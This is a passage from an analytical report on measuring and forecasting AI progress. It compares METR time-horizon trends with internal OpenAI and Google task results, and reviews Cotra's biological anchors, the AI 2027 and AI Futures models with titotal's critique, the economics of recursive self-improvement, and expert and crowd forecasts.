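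Some of the inputs to AI progress can't keep growing as they have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agent usage a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At that rate, the figure would pass $780,000 a day within a year. Prices may fall and the company pays less than list price, but the growth would still have to slow. If the slope of AI progress depends on this growth, it could change again.

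### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

All of these measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer or a fixed marking scheme can score. OpenAI and Google have also published success rates on tasks that their own researchers gave to AI agents. Naam compared these success rates with the horizons implied by the benchmark trends, using the stricter standard of 80% success.

| Company | Task length at 80% success | Horizon extrapolated from benchmarks, as a multiple |
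|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 |

The multiples imply benchmark horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's agents and 6 hours for Google's. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

Part of the gap arises because METR and the companies determine human task times differently. METR times skilled people who are often new to a particular program, while a company's researchers estimate how long a task would take someone who knows the work. Naam notes that METR had estimated this difference at up to a factor of ten. Even if the full factor of ten applies here, a gap of a factor of about 3 remains for OpenAI and about 4 for Google.

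A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. Naam bases this on OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks imply.

OpenAI's own figures help explain this. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates gives a rough estimate of the time horizons, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

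| Measure | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data therefore show fast progress by one standard and slow by the other. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are particularly uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. Still, the calculation shows that comparing growth rates requires using the same success rate for both series. The evidence against fast progress is also weaker than Naam's comparison suggests, since a five-month doubling time at 50% is between METR's estimates for fits starting in 2019 and 2023.

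Researchers' choice of tasks could also hide progress. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder work, and two tasks that both take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. Success rates would then rise more slowly than ability. They could also rise faster than ability if researchers learn which tasks suit agents and stop giving them the others. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A shift from coding tasks to monitoring tasks would therefore raise the overall success rate even if the agents had not improved.

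METR's November update also found that AI performance differed between kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by letting it try a coding problem many times and rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. A faster trend on coding tests may therefore be real but still be weak evidence of how quickly AI is learning to choose a research direction.

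METR's limitations include this problem, since AECI concentrates on tasks with clear answers. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, so the resulting error could overstate or understate growth in those effects.

### Data that could settle it

To find out whether the slope changed, researchers would need to score old and new models on the same tasks, with the same rules for handling cheating and enough tasks that take a person several weeks. METR's longer task set makes part of this possible for models that are still available. Some of the tasks should stay secret until after the test so that developers can't prepare for them. A forecaster could then fit the old trend using only models up to a date chosen in advance and check whether later models fall outside the range it predicts. A moderate change in slope can take many observations to detect, so the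 tests should include unreleased and intermediate models, but several versions of one model shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Measuring progress on real work also requires a fixed sample of tasks. OpenAI could keep a few hundred research tasks from early 2026, with their original files and records of how long people took, and give them to each new model. The results would show whether agents had improved at the same work or researchers had changed what they asked for. Publishing success rates for both short and long tasks would replace the rough 80% estimates above with direct measurements.

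Finding the cause requires data on inputs. Anthropic could publish monthly figures for training compute, experimental compute, research staff, spending on training data and use of AI agents, starting well before October 2025, with each series set to 100 at the start to hide the actual amounts. If growth in research staff and experimental compute sped up first, the case for AI as the main cause would weaken. If AI use grew quickly while the other inputs kept their old pace, that case would be stronger, though not conclusive.

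An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using either its newest model or its model from a year earlier, give both groups the same compute, and compare how much each improved a model's training. The test would have to last long enough to include failed ideas and delays in getting results. It would measure the effect on research itself, unlike counts of lines of code or employees' opinions.

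## Formal and informal forecasts of advanced AI compared

If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR believes it is at Anthropic, forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people need to account for this. A trend model can't do so directly, so some forecasters have built mechanistic models of AI progress, while others rely on their own judgement or on the median answer of a crowd. Most of the predicted events haven't happened yet, so nobody can score the final dates, but some of the models' inputs have already proved right or wrong.

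### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could train an AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She compared how much computation this would take with how much would be available.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train an advanced AI, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called biological anchors. Some start from the computing capacity of a human brain and vary how far ahead the AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. The highest anchor is 10⁴⁵ operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over evolution. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³. Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement and combined them.

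She then projected how much companies would spend on training, how cheap computing would become and how much more efficient algorithms would get. Multiplying these gives effective compute, and the AI becomes possible when this reaches the requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A simplified version shows how much one input can matter. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ operations, twelve powers of ten above GPT-3, and effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Then

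years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, including a factor of 1.3 from better algorithms. Later data from Epoch AI put total growth at 10.7 times a year, including a factor of 3.0 from algorithms.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date reached |
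|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's input) | 3.6 times | about 2042 |
| 1.7 times (the study she relied on) | 4.7 times | about 2038 |
| 3.0 times (Epoch AI's data) | 8.3 times | about 2033 |
| 3.0 times, with the other inputs also corrected | 10.7 times | about 2032 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's median because the example uses a single requirement, while she also gave weight to much larger ones. But correcting the algorithmic input alone makes the date nine years earlier, and correcting everything else moves it only one more year earlier.

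Cotra based this input mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can't directly optimise a kind of AI that nobody has built. She wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet had become easy and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks.

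By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended model in which AI speeds up research, and its median was 2043. John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got 2030.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method. His essay begins with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky argued that forecasters can learn very little from the brain's computation about when AI will arrive, because researchers will use different methods from evolution's and will probably discover new ones that need far less computation. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

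He seems to have been right about the direction of the error but not its cause. Astral Codex Ten finds no change of method by 2026 large enough to be the kind he expected, and progress came largely from more computation, as Cotra had assumed. The blogger nostalgebraist made a more useful criticism at the time, that the elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported inputs. His main example, the falling price of computing, turned out not to be the problem, but he also mentioned algorithms.

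### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind the scenario's dates. The model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, 30 times as fast and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per engineer.

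Their simpler method extends METR's time horizon at 80% success. It starts from the 15 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Eli Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months. They gave about equal odds to a constant doubling time and to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, with a 10% chance of a slowdown. They then added a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap, and shortened the total because AI would help with the research along the way.

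Their second method starts from the date when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research problems that METR also uses. It then adds time for the abilities this test doesn't measure. The forecasters estimated the time for each ability in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The last column averages the forecasts of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

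| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialist knowledge of the company's work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

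This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same dates for RE-Bench, so their disagreement comes from the gaps. FutureSearch's gap estimates total about 32 months more than Lifland's, and 12 of those months come from working without tests or clear instructions. The separate estimates identify a source of disagreement that someone could study directly, which the final dates alone would not do.

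A list of gaps may also be incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people discover more gaps each time AI passes the known ones. The reply there is that earlier tests were more obviously far from the final goal, with the concession that people once thought chess required general intelligence. The row for anything overlooked allows for this, but its figure is a guess.

### A curve that reaches infinity

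In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal derived an equation for the accelerating curve, which Lifland and Jurkovic had described only in words:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(−k)

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time, α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, and k is ln 2 / −ln(1 − α). With a T₀ of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, k is about 6.6. The bracket reaches zero after T₀/α, or 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite, as world population did in the hyperbolic formula of 1960.

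The infinite point doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The next table shows the time to each threshold, before adjusting for cost or AI's help with research. A year of work here means 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
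| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, starting from a time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by 16 months at most. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but using it adds only eight months. The shape of the curve largely determines the date, and METR's measurement of the current horizon has little effect. The full simulation was more sensitive to the starting horizon because it also used other curves. titotal reports that when a Reddit user started it at 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still 2026, but the median was 2035.

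titotal also found that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past data poorly once it included AI's help with research. Run backwards, the model implied that this help had made progress 66% faster since 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The model's authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but then typed their own dates into the simulation. To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting the record. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

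Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent their model, and they withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. They still thought acceleration plausible, because someone who can do a 100-year task may need few new skills for a 1,000-year one. They also argued that a forecaster can't wait for data on every important factor, and that leaving a factor out is also a choice. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly defends them, arguing that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places.

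Their argument gives some reason to expect acceleration eventually, but none to choose 10% or a 2025 start. Lifland had already revised the model in May to vary the percentage and often delay the start, which moved his medians to 2029 and 2030.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December. It still uses METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. But it calculates the growth of effective compute from chips, staff, experiments and AI's own contribution, so a slowdown in any of these makes the predicted date later. Once coding is automated, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

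With Lifland's central estimates, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| New values for inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | about 1 year |

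The biggest correction came partly from a hidden assumption. In the old model, permanently doubling research effort also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, as if ideas never became harder to find. A coding mistake had also exaggerated AI's contribution. In one example, research ran 3.06 times as fast instead of the 1.87 times Lifland and Jurkovic had intended. They estimated that the mistake changed their median forecast by about nine months.

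Only about 0.6 years of the five-year change in the forecast came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of it came from the forecasters reconsidering their views, which they could have done in April. When the project graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, it also found that measurable progress in 2025 had been slower than forecast, at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

The new model's forecast still depends on the shape of one curve, the growth of the time horizon. Kokotajlo's settings, which include an accelerating time horizon, give automated coding in 2029. If he assumes a constant doubling time and keeps his other settings, he gets 2034, or 2030 if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it had recently.

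AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon reversed this shift, moving Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. A later update in 2026 made the dates slightly earlier again, and AI Futures Project said it had improved both the model and the evidence behind it.

### When AI research feeds on itself

These models represent a change in conditions as a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Whitfill and colleagues left this loop out of their modeling. The loop lasts only if research effort grows faster than ideas become harder to find.

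Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

One analysis put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year. At that return, each time efficiency rises by 1%, research effort must also rise by about 1% to keep progress at the same rate. The analysis measured AI capability in ECI points and estimated that an efficiency gain of about 15% adds one point. Progress therefore speeds up by itself only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15%.

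The best available figure is lower, at about a 9% productivity gain per ECI point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent, AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, so the true average is likely to be lower still.

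However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight all of it, the recent effect would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing.

The threshold is also uncertain. The next table shows its value under other published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, with research effort still tripling each year.

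| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, 9% would be enough. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore shows what to measure, but not yet whether AI is above the threshold.

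Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose a company's training cost is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process almost free would almost double overall efficiency, but further gains would then depend on the other process. AI might also improve quickly at coding and mathematics but slowly at other work.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't prove that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled is compatible with either case.

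The AI Futures Model instead estimates whether the feedback loop would speed up after AI has taken over all AI research. In Lifland's median case, improvements in research taste alone would not speed it up, because each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations.

### Experts, superforecasters and crowds

Published dates for advanced AI often refer to different events.

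| Forecast | Made in | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 2020 | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2052 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Lifland, second method | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| Lifland, after his own adjustments | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
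| FutureSearch, after its own adjustments | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | December 2025 | AI replaces a company's coders | late 2030 |

The two survey answers are 69 years apart because the questions were worded differently, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The last four forecasts are easier to compare because they all concern coding, but AI that replaces a company's coders would be easier to achieve than a superhuman coder. The *AI 2027* forecasts also assume no war, pandemic, serious supply disruption or deliberate slowdown.

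Only short-range forecasts can be checked so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts, other experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Among other questions, participants forecast AI scores on three standard tests by mid-2025, and AI did better on all three than most of them expected. On average, superforecasters had given results that good a probability of roughly 7% to 20%, and AI experts roughly 21% to 44%. AI systems also achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

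Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the experts' errors were smaller. A forecaster who underestimated AI progress in general would have been wrong on all four questions, so they don't count as four independent failures.

Experts and superforecasters later also forecast how much AI progress might accelerate. In a small study by Cunningham and colleagues, which METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave it an 8% chance, and it is too early to score either forecast.

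Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a long-running question about the first general AI system. The median answer fell from around the middle of the century at the start of 2022 to the early 2030s about two years later. The crowd started close to Cotra's date and moved in the same direction, without sharing a model. Some users had probably read her report, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so a superhuman coder might not qualify.

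AI Futures Project reported that by December 2025, an average of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold had a median of 2030. That was close to the new model's date for automated coding, but the forecasts and the model predicted different events.

### What explicit models add

Other people could trace why Cotra's forecast failed. Her projections of spending and computing prices were nearly right, and the main error was in one number from one study. By contrast, when Metaculus users moved their median forecast by two decades, nobody could tell whether they had changed their minds about computation, algorithms or the meaning of general AI.

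A visible error can go uncorrected for months. From April to December 2025, the *AI 2027* model included the assumption that ideas don't get harder to find, although anyone could read the code. By contrast, Metaculus users could change their forecasts the day a new AI model came out.

Judgement sometimes seemed to improve on the models too, though neither of the two cases here is settled. In April 2025 Lifland moved his forecast from 2028 to 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown faults, and by December he thought the later date looked more accurate. Kokotajlo trusted the new model more than his intuition and moved his forecast towards its later dates, but within months he moved it earlier again.

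Explicit models also leave their builders a lot of freedom. Farmer and Lafond's random walk has only a few parameters, nearly all calculated from data. The *AI 2027* model has many parameters chosen by judgement, and its builders also chose the shape of the curve that way. Simulations with thousands of random draws can make such choices look precise. Cotra used single values for inputs such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which probably helped make her range too narrow. Lifland's December 2025 forecast has an 80% range from 2027 to 2085, which reflects the uncertainty better but gives planners little help.

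*The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of titotal's technical criticism but defends using such forecasts. It argues that people who ignore a doubtful model still act on some unchecked assumption about the future, often that little will change. titotal had recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty, but the paper argues that the best policies for AI arriving in three years and in thirty may differ so much that no single plan suits both.

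This defence works best for readers who know how uncertain the model is. titotal objected that casual readers might take the data and graphs for rigorous evidence, and that some people were basing life decisions on the forecast. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, and one video about the scenario had millions of views. The scenario's year was earlier than any of its authors' median forecasts. Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared readers would then dismiss the forecast altogether. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a disclaimer saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. The next month, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead complained that news articles contained substantial errors about how their forecasts had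 changed.
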